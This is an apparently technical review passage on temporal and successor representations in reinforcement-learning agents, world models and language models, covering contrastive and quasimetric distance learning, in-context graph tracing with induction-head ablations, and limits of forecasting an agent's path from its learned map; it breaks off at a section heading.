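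Symmetric states in this maze have equal values, which is probably why a value-learning network groups them. But routes from two matching dead ends merge before they reach the goal, so the states also share part of their future, which could also explain the grouping. The U-shaped corridor with food in squares 4 and 5 would distinguish between these explanations, because squares 1 and 8 are symmetric but have different futures.

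PPO's grouping is easier to interpret. Squares where the best move is to go left can be many steps apart, so an agent can solve a navigation task with a representation organized mostly by what to do next.

### Place-like units in navigation agents

Some navigation agents develop units that respond to particular places, and these units could be mistaken for evidence of a predictive map. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) trained agents to find an invisible goal in a virtual maze from a first-person view. In the main design, each of 16 visual features triggered a fixed chain of 71 units that became active one after another. The features were sparse, with about 2.5% active at a time.

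After training, many units in the chains responded mainly in one part of the maze. The hidden units of an agent with an LSTM, a widely used network with a learned memory, did not have such localized responses. But the LSTM agent in this comparison received dense visual input, so the difference could come from the input, the type of memory or both. Performance also depended on the combination of input and memory. With sparse input, the chains reached the goal in 86% of trials and the LSTM in 56%. With dense input, the chains reached it in 71% and the LSTM in 93%.

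The place-like units may not involve prediction. A unit late in a chain becomes active a fixed number of steps after the agent sees a certain feature. Because the trained agents followed habitual routes, they would often be in the same place after that delay. The experimenters had built this memory into the network, and training determined only what triggered it.

The agents did use the spatial information. Lin and colleagues scrambled the output connections of the 32 units in a later layer that carried the most information about location. This lengthened the average trip from 1,065 to 2,794 frames, while scrambling the 32 least informative units did not hurt performance.

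*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) studies PPO agents with a learned memory navigating a maze whose shortcut was open only some of the time. Individual units developed stable responses to location early in training, before the agents had fully learned to use the shortcut. But activity across the whole layer depended more on the agent's trajectory than on its current location.

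Liu and Borisyuk interpret this as a representation of the planned path. It resembles the finer map that separates "in J on the way to C" from "in J on the way to D". But a network with memory could also distinguish two trajectories by where the agent has been. Fang and Stachenfeld's simulation of an alternating T-maze shows the difference between representing the past path and the planned one. Their agents ran down the same corridor before turning left on some trials and right on others, and a fading trace of recent images let them remember the previous trial. Networks with and without a predictive objective distinguished the two kinds of trial at the start of the corridor, where the memory was fresh. Only in the predictive network did the distinction strengthen again near the turn. However, the comparison network's prediction module was untrained.

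Training for reward alone therefore does not reliably produce temporal organization. Such organization is more likely in an agent that learned to predict many different outcomes or its own future representations, in an environment where the same states reliably follow one another. Without such training, the network may represent states as close together because they look alike, are equally valuable or require the same action. The distance between them would then be a poor guide to where the agent is going.

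## Networks trained to represent distance in time

Researchers can also train a network to represent time directly. Their training requires temporal structure, so these networks cannot show whether it arises on its own, and they provide little evidence about agents trained in other ways. They do show what such structure looks like and what an agent can do with it. Some studies also measured the same network without the temporal training, which shows what ordinary training had left out.

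### Learning to recognize a state's own future

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used it to teach agents to reach whatever state they are given as a goal. The training uses recorded trips and no rewards:

1. Pick a state s from a recorded trip.
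2. Draw a random delay, with each extra step γ times as likely as the one before, and take the state that follows s after that delay. This is the positive example.
3. Take a state from the future of some other randomly chosen moment, usually on a different trip. This is the negative example.
4. Score both pairs, then adjust the network to raise the positive pair's score and lower the negative one's.

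The network computes one list of numbers for the current state, φ(s), and another for the possible future state, ψ(g). In the full method, φ also takes the agent's action as an input. The score f(s, g) is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into the probability that the pair is positive.

Let p(g | s) be the chance of drawing g in step 2, and p(g) the chance of drawing it in step 3. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the pair (s, g) is positive with probability p(g | s)/[p(g | s) + p(g)]. A perfectly trained network outputs exactly this probability, and solving for the score gives

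f*(s, g) = log[p(g | s)/p(g)].

If the delay can be zero, the draw in step 2 picks the state t steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so p(g | s) equals (1 − γ)M(s, g). The score is therefore the log of the discounted future visits to g relative to how common g is.

Dividing by how common a state is can change which states count as close. In the two linked triangles, M(3, 4) was larger than M(3, 1), although state 4 is across the bridge. With γ at 0.9, the ideal scores reverse the order:

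| Possible future of state 3 | Share of discounted future visits | Share of all visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 4, across the bridge | 0.177 | 0.214 | −0.19 |
| State 1, in the same triangle | 0.164 | 0.143 | 0.14 |

An agent in state 3 visits state 4 slightly less than usual in its near future, and state 1 slightly more.

To reach a goal, the agent chooses the action with the highest score. The goal's overall frequency is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice. Like M, the score describes the policy that produced the recordings, which may not be the best policy for reaching the goal.

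The score also depends on how much information the network receives about what the agent is doing. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) gave φ the agent's next three actions instead of one. Success rates rose by an average of 31.7% on manipulation tasks with recorded data, and by 93.1% on tasks where agents collected their own experience. On one puzzle with noisy recordings, success rose from 1% to 42%. A run of actions reveals more about where an agent is heading than a single noisy action does. Part of the gain may have come from steadier behavior, because the agents normally carried out all three actions before choosing again.

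### Why distance in time needs a direction

Temporal distance is a learned measure of how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. It can differ by direction. For example, an agent might jump off a ledge in one step but need six steps to get back up. An ordinary distance has to be the same in both directions, so a network that learned one by minimizing squared error on the two trips would predict 3.5 for both, which is wrong each way. If there were no path back, the return distance would be infinite, and no single value could approximate both distances.

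A quasimetric drops the requirement of symmetry and keeps the other main properties of a distance. It is never negative, the distance from a state to itself is zero, and it obeys the triangle inequality:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

One way to build a quasimetric into a network is to add a directed part to an ordinary distance. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, used a formula of this form:

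d(x, y) = ‖u(x) − u(y)‖ + maxⱼ max(0, hⱼ(y) − hⱼ(x)).

The network computes two lists of numbers, u and h, from each state. For the ledge, one number in each list is enough. Let u be 1 and h be 5 at the top, and let both be 0 at the bottom. The distance going down is then 1 + 0 = 1, and the distance going up is 1 + 5 = 6.

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proved that the lowest cost of getting from one state to another is always a quasimetric. The triangle inequality holds because going through y is one way to get from x to z, so the lowest cost from x to z cannot exceed the lowest cost of going through y. An agent's actual costs may violate this inequality. For example, an agent might go straight from x to y and from y to z, but wander when it starts from x with z as its goal.

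### Joining short trips into long routes

The triangle inequality lets a network infer routes that nobody has traveled. Suppose one recorded trip visits squares 1, 2 and 3, and another visits 3, 4 and 5. Contrastive training never presents 5 as part of 1's future, because no trip goes from 1 to 5. But each recorded step shows that two squares are at most one step apart, so by the triangle inequality the distance from 1 to 5 is at most four steps. If a third trip goes straight from 2 to 4, that limit falls to three.

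Wang and colleagues trained a quasimetric to make distances between random pairs of states as large as possible, while keeping the distance across each recorded step no greater than the length of that step. With the limit alone, the network could set every distance to zero. They compare the method to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is taut. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the learned distance between two states is the length of the shortest route between them.

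The method assumes that actions have predictable results. Where chance plays a part, one lucky step would set an upper limit on the learned distance, as if the agent could repeat that step at will. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must reach a hilltop, where gravity and momentum make many moves hard to reverse. Trained on recordings of random driving, the method produced distances that closely matched the true ones, while the same training with a symmetric distance did not.

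A method with the right geometry can still do poorly on harder tasks. In robot manipulation results compiled by Korniak and colleagues, the quasimetric method succeeded no more than 5% of the time on any task with standard recordings. Ordinary contrastive learning averaged 29% on both the cube and the puzzle tasks. The comparison is not exact, because the contrastive agents also used a more flexible type of policy.

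Contrastive scores depend on the recorded agent's habits, but the quasimetric does not, so a network can represent temporal distance accurately without representing what an agent usually does.

### The states between a start and a goal

A contrastively trained network can also help predict where a trip is likely to pass. *Inference via Interpolation* (Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues, 2024) showed that, under certain assumptions, the representations of likely intermediate states lie near a line between the representations of the start and the goal.

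Their network has one encoder, ψ, and a matrix A that turns the representation of a state into a prediction of its future representation. The score for a pair is −½‖Aψ(x₀) − ψ(x)‖², so it is highest when the prediction is exact. The proof makes two main assumptions:

- Across all the data, the representations follow a bell curve centered on zero, with the same variance c in every direction.
- Training reaches its ideal result, so the exponential of the score is proportional to p(x | x₀)/p(x).

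The waypoint is a state drawn from the start's discounted future, and the goal is a state drawn from the waypoint's. What happens after the waypoint must depend only on the waypoint. Given the start ψ₀ and the goal ψ₊, the waypoint's representation then follows a bell curve with mean

μ = Σ(Aψ₀ + Aᵀψ₊), where Σ⁻¹ = [c/(c + 1)]AᵀA + [(c + 1)/c]I.

Σ is the covariance, which measures the spread around the mean. In the simplest case, where A is the identity matrix and c is large, Σ is about ½I and the mean is halfway between the start and the goal. With c = 100, a start at (−12, 4) and a goal at (8, 10), the expected waypoint is (−2, 7). The standard deviation is about 0.7 in each direction, which is small compared with the distance of about 21 between the start and the goal. Three successive waypoints would be expected at about (−7, 5.5), (−2, 7) and (3, 8.5).

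Both conditions matter. If c is 0.01, the formula divides the sum of the start and goal by about 101, so every waypoint ends up near zero instead of being spread along the line between them. If A is the identity, the score is the same in both directions, which suits a random walk but not a ledge that an agent can drop off but not climb back up. If A is a rotation, the waypoint is halfway between a forward prediction from the start and a backward prediction from the goal, and may not be on the line between the start and the goal.

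Eysenbach and colleagues tested the idea in a maze, using a simple controller that could reach nearby goals but not distant ones. Following inferred waypoints raised its success on the hardest goals from 18% to 84%. Waypoints from VIP, another method for learning temporal distances, did not improve its performance. VIP's representations probably contain similar information, so a network can encode temporal distance without making the straight lines between its representations meaningful.

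It remains unknown how far real networks can depart from the assumptions before the result fails. The formula also requires a known goal, and its waypoints reflect typical behavior in the recordings, so it does not reveal which goal an agent has chosen.

### Adding a temporal cost to a world model

World models, which predict the consequences of actions, provide a direct test of what ordinary predictive training leaves out. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA, plans by predicting the outcomes of many action sequences and choosing the sequence that ends closest to the goal. It measures closeness by Euclidean distance, so it works well only if that distance shrinks as the agent makes progress.

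Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, tested whether Euclidean distance shows which of two states is fewer steps from a later state. In two simulated mazes, AntMaze and FourRoom, they took pairs of states on the way to the same later state, one of them five steps closer, and counted how often the closer state had the smaller distance. Euclidean distance was a useful guide over short separations. But when the later state was about 90 to 110 steps away, it ordered the pairs correctly only 53.4% of the time in AntMaze and 50.3% in FourRoom, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

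Distances between rows of M also level off, so the result does not rule out a successor representation with a short horizon. LeWorldModel's protection against collapse may also contribute. It pushes the representations to vary equally in every direction, so fast-changing features affect the distance as much as slow-changing ones. A successor representation gives slow patterns more weight.

Yu and Ye then trained a small additional network on sets of three states from the same trip. It learned to place the first state closer to one that came soon after it than to one that came later. At long range, the new distance ordered 67.7% of pairs correctly in AntMaze and 61.5% in FourRoom. The test may have slightly favored this distance, because a planner that was already using it produced the routes.

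LeWorldModel stayed frozen, so the small network could use only information that the model already stored. Predictive training had therefore kept information about temporal order but had not made distances in the representation reflect that order.

Replacing the Euclidean distance with the new one raised average planning success on four tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%. One task, moving a cube with a robot arm, also used a shorter planning horizon, but the improvement is almost the same without it, from 32.9% to 62.9%. When Yu and Ye scored every state along the imagined path instead of only the last few, success on the cube task fell to 4.0%, possibly because the arm must make preparatory moves that still look far from the goal.

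A measure that orders states better by their distance in time can still lead to worse planning. In *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) trained the same type of world model together with a directed temporal cost. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the rank correlation with the number of steps between states was 0.65 for LeWorldModel's Euclidean distance and 0.95 for the learned cost. Yet planning with the learned cost succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for Euclidean distance in the same retrained network. Most of the additional failures came after the agent had touched the block, when success depends on precise position and angle.

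In their tests, the original LeWorldModel already succeeded 83.6% of the time on Push-T and 97.4% on a two-room navigation task, where the learned cost raised success to 100%. The largest gain was on the cube task, where Euclidean planning rose from 68.0% to 82.2% after temporal training, although the planner did not use the temporal cost. How much the representation lacked before temporal training therefore depended on the task and on what the planner needed from it.

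### Directed distances for visual control

An agent can also use temporal distance while it learns a policy, so that it needs no search when it acts. Yuan and colleagues started from frozen LeWorldModel features and learned a directed distance from recorded trips. They then trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that made the most progress toward the goal. Compared with plain imitation using the same type of policy, success rose on all four main tasks:

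| Task | Plain imitation | With temporal training |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 74.7% | 84.0% |
| Two rooms | 94.7% | 100% |
| Reaching | 68.0% | 100% |
| Cube | 91.3% | 97.3% |

The temporally trained policy received both the new representation and the weighting, so the comparison does not show which of them helped. Yuan and colleagues also provide weaker evidence than Yu and Ye about what the original features lacked, because they only plotted the first two principal components, where temporal order was less apparent before training than after.

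The learned distances were strongly directional only on Push-T, where the distance was greater for the return trip in 93% of pairs. On the other three tasks, the share was between 50% and 58%. Even the Push-T result may not mean that the moves are hard to reverse. If the recordings mostly show the block moving toward its target, they contain few examples of return trips, which makes it hard to distinguish impossible trips from ones that were simply not recorded.

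Removing the directed part lowered this system's success on Push-T only slightly, from 90.7% to 90.0%. In a similar test by Bai and Xiong, using a symmetric distance reduced success on the same task from 85.3% to 57.3%. One possible reason for the difference is that Bai and Xiong's temporal training also changed the encoder, so a badly fitting distance could distort the whole representation, whereas Yuan and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and gave the policy the original features too.

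The learned distance's long-range accuracy did not reliably predict the policy's performance. On the cube task, the distance had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the number of recorded steps, yet the policy nearly always succeeded. The distance fell after 72% of single steps, which may be enough for the weighting. Among six additional tasks, a maze called PointMaze had the highest correlation, 0.74, and the most reliable progress from step to step. It was also the only one where the method did clearly worse than a simpler imitation method, succeeding 11.3% of the time compared with 28.7%.

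### Contrastive training of robot policies

In the systems above, the goal is a state, but a robot that follows instructions has a goal in words, and the same instruction applies to every moment of a task. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted contrastive learning to this case in a model that produces robot actions from camera images and instructions. Training matches each instruction to moments from its task and gives a moment n steps before completion a weight proportional to γⁿ. Under ideal training, the score for the correct instruction then rises by −log γ at each step. With the paper's γ of 0.995, it would rise by about 0.5 over 100 steps.

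To measure the effect, they trained a second model in the same way but without the contrastive objective. Both models then practiced on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and took further tests under changed conditions:

| Test | Without contrastive training | With contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Different starting position for the robot | 56.1% | 72.4% |
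| Objects in swapped positions | 13.8% | 24.3% |
| New instruction in a familiar scene | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| Objects with a different appearance | 84.5% | 82.3% |

Imitation alone was nearly enough under familiar conditions, so success there gave little sign that the representation was missing anything. The difference appeared mainly when the robot had to do more than repeat a practiced movement.

Zhang and colleagues also scored a recording of a robot putting shoes in a box, a task from a set the model had not trained on. With the correct instruction, the score rose unevenly from 0.28 to 0.57 as the robot worked. With an instruction about objects that were not there, it stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. This is only one recording, but it suggests the score reflects progress toward a stated goal.

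Some of the benefits may not come from representing time. The contrastive objective also teaches the model which instruction belongs to which behavior, and this alone could help with new instructions. Training a third model that matched instructions to behavior but gave every moment the same weight would separate the two effects.

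## Language models that learn a map from a sequence

The networks described so far learned their temporal structure, if any, during training. A language model can also adapt to a new environment from the text it is reading, without any change to its connection strengths, which researchers call in-context learning. Experimenters can invent an environment that the model cannot have seen in training and record how its activations change from word to word. Most of these experiments use random walks, which have no goal, so they test for a map and not for a plan.

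### The graph tracing task

In the graph tracing task, which Park and colleagues introduced, the experimenters place common, unrelated words on a hidden graph and write out a random walk over it. The model sees only the list of words and has to continue it with a neighbor of the last word. A small grid shows the idea:

```
fig   car   sun
box   egg   map
```

A walk might read "fig car sun map egg box fig". The next word can be "car" or "box", because both are neighbors of "fig". The model's score is the total probability it gives to valid next words.

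Park and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on a four-by-four grid, a ring and a hexagonal lattice. For the ring, the text consisted of randomly chosen pairs of neighbors instead of a walk. As the text grew longer, the average activations for the words came to match the hidden layout. The words' ordinary meanings still dominated in early layers. For example, "apple" and "orange", which were far apart on the ring, were close together in layer 6 but on nearly opposite sides by layer 26. Smaller and larger models from two families gave similar results.

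The days of the week were harder to rearrange. Their familiar order remained dominant, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth principal components. Given enough text, the model still predicted well under the new order.

Dirichlet energy, which is low when linked words have similar activations, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the layout before it can make valid predictions. They also compared the model with an imaginary memorizer that succeeds whenever it has already seen the relevant word. With n words on the graph and a text of l words, they estimated its success rate as

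1 − [(n − 1)/n]ˡ.

For a grid of 25 words, this gives 87% accuracy after 50 words. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster, and the turning point came later on larger grids. A memorizer that needed to see each word twice did not fit Llama's results either. These comparisons rule out two simple kinds of memory, but not a copying mechanism that needs more repetition.

Park and colleagues then tried to move the model to another position on the graph by changing the last word's activations along the first three principal components to match the average for a different word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word 77% of the time on the ring and 68% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. Random changes had no such effect. The components therefore influence the predictions, but the change may simply have caused the model to process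 the last word as the other word and predict what usually follows it, without using any distances.

### Comparing a language model with a successor representation

Demircan and colleagues (first posted in October 2024) ran the closest test of a successor representation in a language model. They gave Llama 3 70B a random walk on a graph of 15 words in three communities of five, similar to the graph Schapiro and colleagues had used with people. Each text contained 401 observations, and they repeated the experiment 20 times with newly chosen words.

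The model named the next word correctly 24.3% of the time. Even with a perfect map, the best possible score is 25%, because every word has four neighbors and the walk chooses among them with equal probability. An accuracy of 24.3% therefore means that about 97% of the model's predictions were valid neighbors.

But a score near the ceiling does not require exact knowledge of the links. Someone who knew only which words belonged to each community, and guessed another member at random, would be right 22.5% of the time. Demircan and colleagues therefore had to look at the model's activations to find out what it represented.

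They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 80 layers, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They also ran two simple learners on the same walks. One learned M by temporal differences, with γ at 0.99, and the other estimated the one-step table P by counting transitions. For each state, they looked for the feature that correlated best with each learner's changing entries for that state. The correlations reached 0.62 for M and 0.49 for P. A second method, which compared whole patterns of activity, also showed a closer match to M.

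A linear classifier could also identify the bottleneck words that connect the communities, even in texts with words it had not been trained on. Predicting the next word does not require this information. But the walk always enters a community through a bottleneck word, usually after a period without any of that community's words. The classifier might therefore have detected words returning after a long absence.

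The higher correlation with M has other possible explanations. With γ at 0.99, each row of M eventually sums to 100. If the learner's table started at zero, the learning rate of 0.05 that Demircan and colleagues used would have left the sum below 20 and still rising when the text ended. A feature that only tracked how much text the model had read could therefore correlate with M, but it would be less likely to correlate with P, whose rows always sum to 1. Demircan and colleagues also selected the best match from thousands of features, which tends to raise both correlations.

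The experiment also lacked the conditions that best separate a successor representation from its rivals. The rule for generating the walk never changed, and the comparison did not include a map of shortest paths. The links could be followed in both directions, so the results could not show whether the model represented the future differently from the past.

Demircan and colleagues also looked for the learning signal, the temporal-difference error, and found features that correlated with it at up to 0.60. A measure of how surprising each transition was under P reached only 0.18. This comparison also needs caution because, if the table starts at zero, the error for a word's state is 1 when the word first appears. Early in the text, a feature that only responds to the word would therefore follow the error quite well.

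Switching off the feature that best matched the error, in layer 64, lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, which means the share of valid predictions fell from about 97% to 76%. Later features matched M less well, and the communities became distorted in the next layer. The feature clearly mattered, but the experimenters had removed a possible learning signal rather than an entry in a stored map. They don't describe switching off poorly matching features as a control for the graph, so some of the damage could have come from replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation.

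### A map that the models mostly left unused

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use the map for something other than continuing the walk. They studied four open models, three Gemma 3 models from Google and OLMo 2 13B. The models reliably named a valid neighbor when the walk came directly before the prediction. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, although only an instruction and some formatting separated the walk from the prediction. The models' activations matched the hidden layout about equally well in both cases.

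The main test added a task after the walk. The model read several pairs of words that illustrated a rule and had to apply the rule to another word. In the small grid above, the pair "fig, sun" could illustrate "move two squares to the right", and the correct answer for "box" would be "map". The walk never goes from "box" to "map" in one step, so the model cannot copy the answer from it.

On a four-by-four grid, the open models reached about 40% accuracy at best on both one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, this is close to the 33% that Lepori and colleagues calculated for choosing at random among the words seen next to the given word.

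For the two-step rule, a model can do as well by elimination. Only eight pairs of words in the grid fit the rule, and no word belongs to more than one pair. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so only three remain. A model that picks one of these at random is right a third of the time, even if it has not learned the grid.

The models did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, and some exceeded 75%. Difficulty with the rule therefore cannot fully explain their failure. The problem may have arisen when the grid words appeared again in the examples of the rule, where their activations reflected the layout less accurately than they had during the walk, and longer walks did not help.

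Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of them did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt described the grid, so they could apply the rule. They also usually recognized from a walk that the words formed a grid. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these scores may not apply to them.

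### Demonstrations that lead a model to use its map

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that a different prompt could overcome much of the difficulty. Before the question, they gave the model worked problems, each with its own walk, examples of the two-step rule and a correct answer. The words were names of fruits, and each problem assigned them to new places, so the model could not reuse an earlier map. It could still learn what kind of problem it had to solve.

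Accuracy rose with more demonstrations in nine models from seven families, though each further demonstration helped less. Demonstrations on a graph of a different shape also helped. Lepori and colleagues had tried three worked problems in one prompt without success. However, they had kept every word in the same place and given only three examples of the rule for a five-by-five grid, where Matsutani and colleagues gave ten.

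In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a linear probe could tell which words were neighbors about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, so the map itself did not become more accurate. But it moved to different directions in the activations, and a probe trained with demonstrations failed on activations recorded without them. The model's representations of the words in the examples of the rule also came to match the layout more closely. Lepori and colleagues had found the map degraded at those words. In later layers, attention shifted from the examples to the walk.

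Matsutani and colleagues, like Jiang, tested whether the model used the information by repeatedly removing the directions that probes found, with random directions as a control. Removing the map lowered the probability of the correct answer more than removing random directions did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations than without. This is direct evidence that the demonstrations increased the map's influence on the answer, although the random control does not rule out that the removed directions also contained other useful information.

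Greater use of the map is probably only one reason for the higher scores. The four-by-four problems again had six examples, so elimination left at most three possible answers. It could sometimes leave fewer, because the walks were only 48 to 80 words long and sometimes missed a square, but always included the answer. Demonstrations could teach elimination as well as the use of a map, and Matsutani and colleagues list elimination among the shortcuts that may contribute. Demonstrations also improved performance on visual puzzles, web navigation and the board game Othello, but the researchers did not test whether the models used maps in those tasks.

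### Copying transitions

Continuing a walk requires much less than applying a new rule to the grid. After "fig car sun map egg box fig", a model could predict "car" by copying the word that followed "fig" earlier. Copying always gives a valid answer, because any word that has followed "fig" must be its neighbor. A model that treated links as two-way could also predict "box". Only a model that had inferred the grid would predict a link between "car" and "egg", because the walk has not yet used that link.

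Transformers contain circuits that copy in this way, made of attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. Previous-word heads add information about the preceding word to each word. Induction heads use this information to find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what came next. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* found that small transformers trained on random sequences learn a more refined version, which calculates the probability of each possible next symbol from how often it has followed the current one, in effect computing the one-step table P from the text.

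Arditi, writing for ICLR Blogposts, argued that copying explains the results of Park and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Arditi ranked them by how strongly they behaved like each type, then switched off those at the top of each list:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbors |
|---|---|
| None | About 90% |
| 32 random heads | About 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 60% |
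| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% |
| Top 2 previous-word heads | Below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-word heads | About 30% |

Removing the top 32 previous-word heads erased the grid from a plot of the activations, while removing the top 32 induction heads did not. Arditi concluded that the grid is a by-product of copying. In a walk, the previous word is always a neighbor on the grid, so a head that adds information about it makes the activations of neighboring words more alike. In the simulation described earlier, a single round of this mixing turned random lists of numbers into a recognizable grid.

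A little algebra shows why such a by-product could pass for a successor representation. Let E contain one list of numbers for each word. On a long random walk over two-way links, the words that come before a given word are the same as those that come after it, in the same proportions. Adding the average of the preceding words therefore turns E into

(I + P)E.

The successor representation is I + γP + γ²P² + …, so one round of mixing produces its first two terms, with γ equal to 1. A second round gives I + 2P + P², which also includes states two steps away. All these matrices have the same eigenvectors as M. A network that blends each word with the recent past can therefore acquire much of the geometry of M without predicting anything, which is another reason to be cautious about the correlations in Llama 3 70B.

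Mixing is only part of the explanation. Real heads transform the information they pass on, so the sum above is a simplification. Previous-word heads are active from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Arditi could not explain this delay.

### Evidence for more than copying

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, looked for signs of copying in Gemma 2 27B. After a long walk over a grid of 36 words, they presented a five-word test walk and compared the scores the model gave to neighbors and to other words. In some texts, the test walk had already appeared once near the beginning. This made almost no difference, so they concluded that the model did not rely only on copying. But from the other texts they had excluded only sequences of four or more words from the test walk, so its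 individual steps could still have appeared there. A model that copied single transitions would therefore have gained little from seeing the whole walk.

Activations also followed a straighter path through the five words after a longer text. A straight path makes the next point easier to predict, because one can extend the line. Average straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores for neighbors, but across only five text lengths. Both quantities rose as the text grew, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other.

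A more direct test is to remove the map. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), Jack Ransome identified the three directions that best captured the grid in Llama-3.1-8B for one arrangement of words. Removing them lowered the probability on valid neighbors from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 copying heads instead lowered the probability to 28%, and removing the grid directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

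Ransome concluded that the geometry is part of how the copying heads contribute to performance, not just a by-product. The results show that the directions matter, but accuracy could have fallen even if the model did not use the grid as a map. A copying circuit has to recognize the current word before it can look up what followed it, and the directions that best separate the words also help with that recognition.

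Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to separate copying from inference by transferring activations between texts. They paired a walk on a grid with a walk on a ring that ended in the same word. While Llama-3.1-8B read the ring text, they replaced the last word's activations with those from the grid text. A score of 0 means the model favored the ring's neighbors as before, and 1 means it favored the grid's neighbors as strongly as after reading the grid text. The score was 0.60 when they replaced the activations in layer 16, 0.86 in layer 26 and 0.99 in layer 30.

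From layer 26 on, the change also favored grid neighbors that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues took this as evidence against simple replay of observed transitions. However, the model could have seen those pairs in the grid text, which supplied the new activations. By layer 30 of 32, these activations may already have contained a next word the model copied from the grid text.

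A second intervention is harder to explain in this way. The researchers averaged the difference between activations for grid texts and ring texts over 1,000 texts of each kind, which should remove most details of any single walk. Adding this direction to the activations for new ring texts, at the highest strength they tried, closed 45% of the gap between the two preferences. A random direction of the same size closed 2%, and a direction computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

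The model therefore seems to have a general signal for which kind of graph it is reading about. But the score measures the difference between grid neighbors and ring neighbors, so it would also rise if the added direction only made ring neighbors less likely. The direction had much less effect on the specific grid links missing from the ring text, which the model would have to infer.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also mixed passages from grid and ring walks over the same words. When the mix was equal, the activations contained both layouts, in separate directions. They argued that copying would have produced a single blend. But a blend of two unrelated layouts can still contain the broad patterns of both, so averaging each word with its neighbors might give a similar result.

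They concluded that the model copies transitions and infers structure at the same time. The evidence for copying is stronger, because switching off the relevant heads removes most of the model's ability to continue a walk, while the evidence for inference is mostly indirect. A clearer test would leave one link, such as the one between "car" and "egg", out of every text the model reads, including any that supply activations. If the model still favored "egg" after "car" over words that are equally common in the text but not linked to "car", copying that link could not explain the preference.

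## What a temporal map can and cannot forecast

A random walk has no goal, so an observer with an accurate map of its transitions can forecast it as well as anyone could. An agent pursuing a goal is harder to forecast.

### From a row to a forecast

The observer starts with the row of M for the agent's current state. For the random walk over two linked triangles, with γ at 0.9, the row for state 1 is:

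| Later state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in M | 2.60 | 1.91 | 2.46 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Share of the row | 26% | 19% | 25% | 15% | 8% | 8% |

The entries are not probabilities, because a discounted count of visits can exceed 1, as Chung and colleagues point out. The observer can divide each entry by the row's total of 10 to get its share. Under Janner's interpretation of γ, each share is the probability that the agent is in that state when the future ends. The agent has about a 70% chance of ending in the triangle where it started.

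An event forecast, such as "the agent will reach state 4", needs a correction for repeated visits. Dividing M(s, g) by M(g, g) gives the probability that an agent in s reaches g before the future ends. For an agent in state 1, the probability of reaching state 4 is 1.45/3.01, or 48%.

The observer can also look for bottlenecks, which here are states 3 and 4. An agent heading for the other triangle must pass through them, so they are good guesses for its subgoals. But the method would suggest the same subgoals for this agent, which picks its links at random and has none. Finding a bottleneck is therefore no evidence that an agent intends to cross.

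### A fork and a seven-step walk

When an agent reaches a fork where it has gone left and right equally often, the state two steps along each branch has an entry of ½ × 0.9², or 0.405. As with the trips to C and D in the first maze, the entries are the same even if the agent has already decided. Even odds are the best possible forecast if the agent chooses at random, but not if it has already made up its mind. Because the map is the same in both cases, it can't be used to tell whether looking for more information would improve the forecast.

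A single entry also leaves the timing of a visit unclear, which matters if the forecast is meant as a warning. An entry of 0.478 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive in exactly seven steps, since 0.9⁷ is 0.478, or that it has a 53% chance of arriving at the next step and will otherwise never arrive. Someone who wanted to stop the agent would have seven steps to act in the first case and one in the second. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* makes the related criticism that exponential discounting ties the successor representation to one time scale, while realistic problems occur at many.

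### What several discount factors recover

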